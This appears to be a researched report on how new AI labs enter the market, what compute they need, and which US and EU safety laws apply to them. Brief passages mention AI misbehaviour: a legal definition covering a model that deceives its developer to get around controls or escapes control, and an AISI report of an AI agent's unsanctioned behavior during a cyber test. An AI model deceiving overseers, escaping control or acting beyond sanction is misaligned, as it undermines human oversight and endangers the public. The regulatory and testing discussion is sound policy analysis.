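Thinking Machines Lab's first model needed far less than a gigawatt of computing capacity. The company trained the model, Inkling, from scratch and released it in July 2026 with weights that anyone can download. The company's *Inkling* (2026) reports 975 billion parameters, of which the model uses 41 billion at a time, and about 45 trillion tokens of training data. By a common rule of thumb of six calculations per active parameter per token, that comes to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ calculations, one eighty-fifth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. On the same assumptions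 of H100 speed and $2 an hour, this stage of training would have cost about $21 million, or 1% of the company's first round. Later training by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and experiments would add to that, and could easily multiply the total by five or ten.

Constantin (2026), in *Thinking Machines Inkling*, reported that Thinking Machines admitted its Inkling model was not the best available and aimed it at firms that want to adapt a model to their own work. The company also sells a service, Tinker, that firms can use to do this.

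Safe Superintelligence, which the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started in 2024, raised $1 billion in September 2024 and $2 billion in April 2025, the latter at a valuation of $32 billion. Google's cloud business became its main compute provider that April, supplying TPUs. The lab has not disclosed how many chips it has or where they are. Its $3 billion would pay for a tenth of a gigawatt of compute for about three and a half years if it spent nothing on salaries, so it is presumably betting that a new method will make up for having less compute.

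Reflection AI, founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, has made a compute commitment that looks large next to its funding. In June 2026 it agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for Nvidia GB300 chips through 2029. The $2 billion round it announced in October 2025, led by Nvidia, would cover thirteen months of those payments. The price per chip isn't public, but $150 million a month would rent about 19,000 chips at the $11 an hour that SpaceX's large customers paid for Blackwells, or about 39,000 at the roughly $3,800 a month per chip that FutureSearch calculates for Anthropic's lease. FutureSearch estimates Reflection's total dedicated compute, including a second contract, at 0.08–0.12 gigawatts.

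SpaceX's lease to Reflection, like its leases to Anthropic and Google, is evidence against the idea that AI companies are hoarding chips. Unlike those two, Reflection is a newcomer, and SpaceX may simply not see it as much of a threat.

Much less information is available about Ineffable Intelligence, started by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, and AMI Labs, started by Yann LeCun, who used to run AI research at Meta. FutureSearch's median forecast for Ineffable is 0.11 gigawatts by the end of 2028. FutureSearch inferred this from the company's funding and partnerships because Ineffable has published no capacity or contract values. AMI Labs had no disclosed capacity in late November 2026.

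The newest of these labs, Discovery Loop, opened in August 2026 with Google as a founding investor and cloud partner. Google was reportedly going to supply its compute for at least the first year. Its four founders include Jeff Dean, who had led much of Google's AI work. None of these labs had much of a record as a company when it raised its first billion or got its first big allocation of chips, but investors and suppliers seem to have accepted the founders' records instead. Unknown founders with equally good ideas probably couldn't get the same terms, and their failure to get them wouldn't make the news.

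### Mistral, and developers with too few chips

Mistral took a slower route. Former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded the Paris company in 2023. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, put €1.3 billion into a €1.7 billion round that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. Mistral has released a long series of models, many with open weights, and appeals to European companies and governments that don't want to depend on an American or Chinese supplier. That demand would exist even if Mistral never caught up with the leaders, so its position is less fragile than one would expect from its funding.

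Chinese developers are a harder test of whether limited compute prevents entry, because American export controls restrict the chips they can buy. About 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Some chips reach China despite the controls. In an earlier issue, Stewart (2026) reported trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. That sum would buy roughly 50,000 Blackwells at Bernstein's estimate of their cost. Chinese firms can also rent chips abroad, at least until the new American rules close off Southeast Asia.

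Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, has come closest to the frontier. It put Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale on 23 October 2026 and released the weights on 4 November. The model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that no open-weight model had scored so high against the frontier before. K3.1 Pro cost half as much per token as Opus 5.5.

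Moonshot's shortage of chips hurt sales of its models more than their development. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled its previous model, Kimi K3, in July, because it didn't have enough compute to serve them.

DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund and relied on its money, took a different approach to the same shortage. It puts more than 70% of its compute into training and leaves much of the serving to others, according to 张 in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, a Chinese news article on an Epoch AI study. DeepSeek became famous for saying that the final training run of its V3 model had cost only $5.6 million. That figure was an estimate of the cost of renting the chips for that run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

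Moonshot and DeepSeek earn little by American standards. In September 2026, each had annualized revenue of about $1 billion, compared with $1.8 billion for Z.ai and about $0.8 billion for MiniMax. Even including AI revenue from ByteDance and Alibaba, which also have large businesses outside AI, the six companies together earned about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How followers save money

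A follower can skip experiments that the leaders have already run, because researchers publish, change jobs and gossip. Sometimes a rival learns where to look just from hearing that something works. If skipping experiments were the main saving, followers should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs than leaders do. MiniMax does, at 22.6%, but its share would be at least 12.2% without the Hailuo video models, and Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, and it covers only three companies. The absolute amounts are more informative. Z.ai spent about 4% as much as OpenAI on research compute and still produced models good enough to sell.

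Better training methods help too. Inkling is a "mixture of experts", a model whose parameters are divided into many groups, only a few of which process each token. It uses about 4% of its parameters per token, so a conventional model of the same total size would need about 24 times as many calculations to train on the same data. But the leaders can use the same method, so it lowers everyone's costs and doesn't by itself help a follower catch up.

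Followers can learn from a stronger model's outputs, an advantage that leaders don't have. In this practice, called distillation, a developer sends a leading model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The answers provide worked examples of good reasoning or coding that would otherwise require human experts or a lot of trial and error. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude this way, more than it attributed to DeepSeek or Moonshot. Leading labs forbid distillation and try to detect it, so a follower that relies on it could fall further behind if those labs got better at stopping it.

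The fourth saving is on serving. When a developer releases its weights, other companies can run the model on their own chips, so it reaches more users than the developer could afford to serve. This is valuable to a company that has just had to turn away subscribers. In return, the developer gives up pricing power. Z.ai released the weights of a small model, GLM 5.3 Flash, on 26 August 2026. A day later, twelve other companies were selling access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter, and by 15 September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22% in twenty days. DeepSeek gets only about 8% of what customers spend on its models, according to 张.

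Moonshot is trying to recover some of this money. Under its licence for Kimi K3, companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement with Moonshot. It has reportedly sought up to 30% of the related revenue from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. It is unclear whether Moonshot can enforce the licence, because the law has not settled who, if anyone, owns the copyright in a model's weights.

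Finally, a developer can specialize. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation, such as routine back-office processing, and that investment in small, efficient models for particular fields will increase. Customers for this kind of work want reliable results at a low price and have little use for unrelated abilities such as proving theorems.

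### How many months behind?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the best recent measure of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It uses scores from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, the lag is the number of days between its release and the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score.

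On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score among open-weight models, 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Kimi's 93-day lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights. It has grown by a day each day since, and will keep growing until a better open model appears. The lag was 52 days when customers could first pay to use the model. But closed labs may have reached these scores privately well before they released anything, so the gap in what the companies can build is probably longer than the gap in what they sell.

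Earlier open releases had similar lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online tracker that uses the Intelligence Index instead, found a much wider gap of almost ten months for DeepSeek V3 at the end of 2024, narrowing to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. Only 23 of the 324 open models it tracks improved on every open model before them, so most developers of open models lag by more than these headline figures.

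Other methods give slightly longer lags. The lag has averaged four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete.

The most serious objection to the three-month estimate for Kimi is that developers can train towards public tests. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models trailed by four to six months on nine benchmarks with public questions, and by eight to ten months on eight with secret questions. The study covers an earlier set of models and only about 110 data points, but a company that chooses a model by its benchmark scores may well find it further behind in practice. Three months is best treated as the low end, and six or more is quite possible on unfamiliar work.

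Raschka's comparison also shows that having more compute isn't enough. Amazon has vastly more chips than Moonshot, yet its open model came out with a lag of 175 days, compared with 64 for Moonshot's. Amazon may have tried less hard, since it can sell Anthropic's models through its cloud. Ergo was the best American open-weight model at the time, so neither Thinking Machines nor Reflection had a better one to download.

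Even a short lag lowers the price a follower can charge. The cost of getting a given level of performance from AI has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteen-fold a year, according to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026). If that holds, the market price of a model's abilities will have nearly halved for a follower that arrives three months late, and fallen by more than 70% for one that arrives six months late. The leader has the market to itself while the price is high, but the follower has to keep its research costs low enough to recover them at the lower price.

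### Has the compute barrier held?

The pessimistic argument in mid-2025 was mainly about the cost of a single training system. A frontier system cost $5–7 billion in 2024 and $7–11 billion in 2025, and would cost $35–45 billion in 2026, when it would need a gigawatt of power. Only Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had compute on that scale and were trying to build general AI. A new firm would have to raise the money and then wait a year or more for the site, by which time the price would have risen again. Reasoning models raised the barrier further, because training them efficiently takes large groups of chips with very fast links. On this view, the barrier was close to insurmountable for any company without an impressive record.

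By mid-2026, there was a case for more optimism about entry. Investors had been far more willing to fund challengers than the pessimists expected, and the leading developer kept changing. About ten developers were working at scale: five American, four Chinese, and Mistral. A major caveat is that Google, Meta and SpaceX can fund repeated attempts from their other businesses, while most entrants cannot.

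The pessimists were mostly right about the frontier. The five American companies competing there in 2026 are the same five they named in 2025, although xAI is now part of SpaceX. xAI was only two years old when they named it, so a newcomer could reach the frontier, but it had Elon Musk's money and reputation behind it.

A lab can rent computing capacity instead of raising the price of a gigawatt before it starts. Anthropic rents from companies that borrow the money, and Reflection rents on a much smaller scale. The pessimists' arithmetic assumed that a lab must raise the money first, which makes it less convincing than their conclusion. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro also outscored GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, although Moonshot earns about a fortieth of OpenAI's revenue. Either the score overstates Kimi's ability, which the results on secret benchmarks make plausible, or a firm needs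 much less than a frontier training system to get close to the frontier, and probably both are true.

Several well-funded firms stopped competing to build leading models. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s. Less than a year later, Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff, and the remaining company turned to selling AI to businesses. In 2024, Amazon hired much of Adept's team and Google hired the founders of Character.AI, which then began to rely more on other developers' models. In Germany, Aleph Alpha stopped trying to compete with the largest general models and moved to helping companies and public bodies use AI. All four had raised hundreds of millions of dollars, and they changed course when a leading lab's compute bill was a small fraction of what it is now.

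These exits also help explain why investors keep funding new labs. Investors often hold a liquidation preference, which entitles them to get their money back before the founders receive anything if the company is sold. Since large companies are ready to buy teams of good researchers, backing a new lab is less risky than it looks. The billions going into new labs are therefore only weak evidence that investors expect any of them to reach the frontier.

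The hopeful reading fits close followers much better. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax have sold general-purpose models a few months behind the best, with a fraction of the leaders' compute. Staying in this position may be harder than reaching it. Interconnects describes it as perpetual catch-up, in which the closed labs keep opening up more valuable work while the followers drive down the price of older work. In the first half of 2026, Z.ai kept only about 25 cents of each dollar of model-access sales after direct costs. It had kept nearly 49 cents of each dollar from models installed on customers' own premises, but that work was hard to expand, and the company cut it from 74% of revenue to 14% within about a year.

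These four face bigger obstacles than the large contracts. Export controls restrict their access to chips regardless of which contracts Anthropic signs, and the developers would still have to compete with free copies of their own models. A follower in Europe or the United States would feel the contracts more directly, through higher rents and longer waits for computing capacity.

Other firms' gigawatts of compute are even less of an obstacle for a specialist. Inkling's makers spent perhaps a few hundred million dollars on compute, if their final run took a similar share of compute spending to OpenAI's and later training cost as much again. A narrower model could cost far less. Nobody has collected figures on how many such developers have started or failed, so we can't conclude that entry at this level is easy. But neither of the two positions includes a reason why compute should prevent it.

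Firms that build products on other developers' models have gained the most. When 26 companies sell the same model within three weeks, a product developer can switch supplier in an afternoon, or download the weights if it doesn't trust any of them. These firms are more at risk of being bought than of being shut out. Cursor built a popular coding tool largely on other developers' models, and SpaceX bought it in 2026 and used its data to train Grok 4.5.

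## Which safety and compliance duties reach a smaller developer?

A new developer may have safety duties once it trains or sells a model. In the United States, most of the demanding duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they reach few newcomers. The European Union has no such exemption, so some well-funded new labs face stricter rules there than in the United States.

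### Two kinds of trigger

California, New York and Illinois use both training compute and revenue to decide which duties a developer has. Their laws apply to a "frontier developer", which trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP), even if it earns little. A "large frontier developer", which also has annual gross revenue above $500 million, must do much more, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Firms with less revenue are exempt from these additional duties, however powerful their models.

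At the chip speed and price assumed earlier for GPT-6 Astra, a training run that reaches the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold costs about $190 million. A run that reaches the EU's main threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, costs about $19 million. These thresholds don't rise as computing gets cheaper, so they will apply to smaller firms over time unless lawmakers change them.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts a developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold for frontier developers. A company must use that much compute itself to qualify, so a startup that downloads and adapts a huge model doesn't inherit the original developer's duties.

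The revenue test covers sales in the previous calendar year, so money from investors doesn't count. It includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control. Nvidia's revenue would therefore count towards a new lab's $500 million threshold if Nvidia bought the whole lab, but normally not if it bought a small stake.

### What each rule requires

| Rule | Who it covers | Maximum penalty | Main dates |
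|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties above $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models; more duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
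| White House accord | Six companies that signed | None | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report's contents include the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). A company could probably take most of this from its product page.

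A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a safety framework that covers how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it protects its model weights from theft. It must summarise its risk assessments in the transparency report and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

All frontier developers in California have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They may not punish employees who report serious risks. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill.

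New York's law is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

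The threshold for reporting an incident is also high. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or bodily injury, though it must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Few small developers will have to file these reports. Large developers must register with the state every two years and pay a share of the new oversight office's running costs.

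Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the main addition in SB 315, an annual audit by an independent third party. The audit checks whether a large developer complies with its obligations, including its own safety framework, so an auditor could approve a company that follows a weak framework. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, advocates had pushed for audits in California and New York, but neither state kept them in its final law.

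*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that the other Illinois duties closely follow the same template. A small legal team should therefore be able to meet most of the three states' requirements with one set of documents. The incident deadlines differ, but a developer would meet all of them by reporting every incident within 72 hours, and within 24 hours when lives are at risk.

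### The European rules have no revenue exemption

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's July 2025 guidance uses 10²³ FLOP of training compute as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, if it can generate language, images or video. That much compute costs only about $190,000 on the assumptions above, so the basic duties reach many smaller developers.

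The developer must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If it releases the model under a free and open licence, it is generally exempt from the first two duties but still needs the copyright policy and the summary.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the open-licence exemption no longer applies to it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. It can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk despite the compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

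The choice of threshold matters a lot for Inkling, the open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab. By the estimate given earlier, its first stage of training took roughly 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the European threshold. Later training would have to increase the total about ninefold to reach the American threshold.

A developer can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that it complies. The code's transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter is for those whose models pose systemic risk. A company that follows the safety and security chapter writes a safety framework, reports to the Commission's AI Office before release and normally brings in independent evaluators.

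The code gives small and medium-sized companies some simpler ways to comply. The EU's usual definition covers firms with fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A lab with 200 employees, no sales and $2 billion in the bank could therefore qualify, depending on who owns it.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. The proposal did not change the dates for general-purpose models. Those on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027.

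### The White House accord and the state laws

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a safety accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, people with the authority to enforce them, independent audits and a board committee to review progress. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

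The companies later agreed on dates. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each will form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The auditors have no stated deadline for finishing their work.

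The accord puts no duties on smaller developers, but it could influence what customers and lawmakers expect from them, especially if the January standards become a model for the rest of the industry. Smaller developers may have trouble preparing for another federal scheme, a voluntary process for vetting frontier models before release. Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House planned to share details of the process only with selected companies.

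Neither arrangement displaces the state laws. In an executive order, Trump set up a task force to challenge the states' AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal funds. The Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported in June 2026 that the White House had given no sign of carrying out either threat.

Congress could override state AI laws. A draft House bill would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Large developers would instead have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But Congress was still at an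 impasse at the end of September, according to Duball.

The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is possible. A new developer should probably plan to comply with state laws for now.

A federal standard might also simplify compliance without removing the state laws. New York can let developers meet its incident-reporting duty through equivalent federal rules. Illinois has a similar process that also covers risk mitigation and audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The accord probably wouldn't qualify, because Illinois can recognise only federal laws, regulations and guidance documents.

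### Three invented developers

Suppose that in 2028, three companies operate in all three states and sell in the EU. A startup with 30 employees uses $50,000 of compute to adapt Inkling for reviewing building plans. A new lab has raised $2 billion, has no revenue and has just released a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That training run would have cost about $375 million, less than a fifth of what the lab raised. A large lab has $50 billion of revenue and trains models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

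| Duty | Startup | New lab | Large lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report (states) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents (states) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework (states) | No | No | Yes |
| Summarise catastrophic-risk assessments (states) | No | No | Yes |
| Register with the state (New York and Illinois) | No | No | Yes |
| Annual independent audit (Illinois) | No | No | Yes |
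| Documentation and copyright duties (EU) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Risk testing, incident reports and security (EU) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside auditor (White House accord) | No | No | Only if it signed |

None of the duties in the table apply to the startup. In the EU, a company that modifies a model normally takes on the duties of a model developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Inkling, that threshold would be about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or $7 million of computing. The startup used less than 1% of that.

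A smaller developer may owe other duties because of what its product does. If it adapted Inkling to screen job applicants, it would come under the EU's rules for high-risk systems once they apply. Duball notes that American states have also been passing laws on chatbots and automated decisions. Those laws apply to products, so a company can come under them without training a model.

The new lab's legal position depends heavily on where it sells. In the three states, it must publish basic facts about its model, report serious incidents, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The penalty clauses in California and New York name only large frontier developers, so the new lab risks no fine under them even if it breaks these rules. The rules are still legally binding, and a California employee could sue the lab if it punished them for raising safety concerns.

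In the EU, the same lab must test its model for systemic risks and act on what it finds. Its maximum fine would be €15 million, because the cap is the higher of that amount and 3% of revenue, and the lab has no revenue. The large lab could be fined up to $1.5 billion. New York's $3 million maximum for a repeat violation is about half an hour of the large lab's revenue, so the damage to its reputation would probably matter more.

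### Duties that arrive without a law

A startup's first serious compliance demand will probably come from a customer. Before buying software, a bank or hospital often sends the supplier a long security questionnaire, which may include questions about who can see the customer's data, how quickly the supplier will report a breach, which AI model the product uses and how the supplier tested it. Peltz and Lawrence (2025), in *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, expected the act to affect most companies through this kind of vendor check.

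Many business customers also want a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant examines a company's security controls. The more demanding type tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year. A startup that learns about this requirement just before closing its first big sale may have to wait or lose the customer, whereas an incumbent already has the report. Under the test of delay described earlier, this requirement may slow a small firm's entry more than any of the frontier laws.

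Governments add their own conditions when they buy. American federal agencies generally require cloud services to pass a security review called FedRAMP, whatever the supplier's size. A company can avoid the review by selling only to private customers, or it can sell through a larger contractor that has already passed it.

Insurers can exclude AI from a policy or charge more to cover it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional generative AI exclusions, available from January 2026. This matters to a startup because big customers often require suppliers to carry insurance. Without coverage, the startup might have to accept a liability it couldn't pay.

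Cloud and model suppliers also impose conditions through their terms of use. Anthropic, for example, requires businesses that use its models for some high-risk purposes, such as legal or medical advice, to have a qualified person review the output and to tell users that AI was involved. A startup that relies on one supplier could lose its product if it broke such terms. Downloading an open-weight model reduces this risk, but the model's licence may also have conditions, and the company renting out the chips sets its own terms.

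None of these demands has a $500 million exemption. Large customers may accept less paperwork from a small supplier, particularly for a trial, but they don't have to.

### Where the revenue exemption works, and where it doesn't

The revenue exemption in the three state laws is a good answer to the complaint, often made by critics of AI regulation, that it shuts out small firms. Their reasoning is that a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over far more sales. Under Stigler's definition, the framework and the audit aren't barriers to entry, because incumbents bear their cost and most newcomers don't.

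The exemption also weakens the suspicion that the leading labs want regulation in order to burden their rivals. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the Illinois bill, but its audit rule applies to them and exempts a lab with $100 million in revenue. The rule could still give them an advantage over a developer with revenue just above $500 million, which would need a similar audit but have about a hundredth of a large lab's revenue to pay for it.

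Duties increase abruptly at $500 million in annual revenue, though a growing company gets some warning. If a lab's revenue rose from $100 million in 2027 to $2 billion in 2028, it wouldn't become a large frontier developer until January 2029. The delay gives the lab time to hire a compliance team, but the lab could also spend most of a year selling a very capable model to many customers before the main safety duties applied.

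The exemption leaves a larger gap for labs that have plenty of money but no sales. New York's original law would have covered the new lab more fully. It combined thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The lab's $375 million run would have met both. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the state then replaced this compute-based definition of a large developer with the $500 million revenue test. The change brought the law closer to California's but exempted a company that could easily afford to write a safety framework.

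A lab that releases nothing has even fewer duties. The transparency report is due only when a developer deploys a model, and only large developers have to send the states summaries of internal risks. Safe Superintelligence said when it started that it wouldn't sell anything until it had built a safe superintelligence. A lab with that plan could use a very powerful model internally for years without telling the states how it tested the model, as long as no reportable incident occurred.

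Lawmakers could close much of this gap by adding a test based on annual spending on AI research. A threshold of, say, $500 million in either revenue or research spending would cover a lab that trained several models the size of the new lab's in a year, but would still exempt the startup. A capable model trained below 10²⁶ FLOP would remain outside the state laws however much its developer earns.

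## What does frontier safety and compliance cost, and who can afford it?

Safety tests and legal paperwork cost a well-funded lab little compared with computing. The same work could use up much of a smaller company's budget, depending on which costs are fixed and which grow with a model's abilities or its number of users. Developers don't publish full accounts of their safety spending, so any estimate has to combine partial figures, many of them from people arguing for or against regulation.

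### The items on the bill

The most detailed cost estimate is in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules. It covers the European Parliament's draft requirements for general-purpose models, the most demanding version then under negotiation. The table shows its estimates in euros for models trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Item | Public figure | What makes it grow |
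|---|---|---|
| Internal testing for dangerous abilities | €0.36–0.64 million per model | Capability |
| Outside evaluation and red-teaming | €0.10–0.41 million per model | Capability |
| Compliance audit | No established price | Mostly fixed |
| Legal and technical documentation | €0.36 million per model | Mostly fixed |
| Incident reporting | No separate figure | Mostly fixed, until something goes wrong |
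| Protecting model weights from theft | Rarely disclosed | Capability |
| Monitoring of use | About 1% to 24% extra computation per query | Use |
| Insurance | Up to $300 million of cover for OpenAI, premium not public | Capability and use |
| Compute for safety research | 20% of existing compute, promised by OpenAI in 2023 | The developer's choice |

The Future Society assumed that internal testing of a 10²⁴ FLOP model would take five extra people three months, at San Francisco salaries. It added a third to that time for each tenfold increase in training compute. Including outside evaluation and documentation, it estimated a total of €0.82 million for a 10²⁴ FLOP model and €1.41 million for a 10²⁶ FLOP one. The larger model takes a hundred times as much compute to train but costs only 1.7 times as much to test and document.

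Screening what people do with a model costs more as more people use it. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic trained separate models to check users' requests and Claude's answers for dangerous content, which added 23.7% to the computation needed to serve customers. Anthropic later put the extra computation for an improved version at about 1%. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, so the first version would have added about $570 million and the second about $24 million. A developer that spends $10 million on serving would pay the same 1% share for the second version, or about $100,000. Developers also need staff to investigate suspicious accounts, and even a small team has to cover nights and weekends.

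A developer that releases its weights can't monitor use on other people's computers. That saves money, but it also leaves the model easier to misuse. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports, from an analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, that the safeguards are easy to bypass because nobody controls access. The developer can't take the model back, so testing before release matters more.

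The security a lab needs against theft depends mainly on who would want its model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes five levels of protection, from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable state intelligence agencies. A lab with 200 employees faces the same spies as a lab with 5,000 if its model is worth stealing. A lab that rents its chips also has to rely on the data center owner's security.

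Safety research can use as much compute as a developer will give it. In 2023, OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received it. One percent of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 would be $500 million, while 1% of Z.ai's yearly research compute would be about $2 million. Z.ai could match OpenAI's percentage and still run only a tiny fraction as many experiments.

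### Cheap runs in an expensive test

AISI published one of the few measured costs in December 2026, after testing OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated company network that a model tries to break into). According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, and its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. At $168 each, twelve runs would cost about $2,000.

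The range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. If ten people worked on it full time at $200,000 a year each, their time would have cost about $830,000, roughly 400 times as much as the twelve runs. AISI has also released a tool that stops a test once the result is precise enough, which may reduce the cost of runs further.

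A tester can reuse a range for many models, but once every leading model passes, the range can no longer show which of them is more dangerous, and somebody has to pay for a harder one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's earlier range, which simulated a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy, a harder range, had stronger defenses and no deliberately planted way in, but two models beat it the first time AISI used it. The institute's chief executive said he had expected it to last much longer.

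A developer close behind the frontier can get more use out of old tests. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range, so the range can still distinguish between models some months behind the best. This saves the developer money only if it can use the range or build a similar one.

Testing stronger models also requires more secure environments. In October, AISI described security changes to its own evaluations and the work still to do. It has also published an incident report on an AI agent's unsanctioned behavior during a routine cyber test. A small lab without good containment could cause an accident while testing a dangerous ability.

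Private firms sell some of this testing. For example, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers three sets of cyber tests. Outside testers rarely publish their fees. The Future Society puts the outside evaluation of a 10²⁶ FLOP model at €0.41 million. That looks low if each developer has to pay for its own cyber range (a simulated network for testing attacks), but more reasonable if a testing firm can spread the cost over several customers.

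### What a $10 million program would mean

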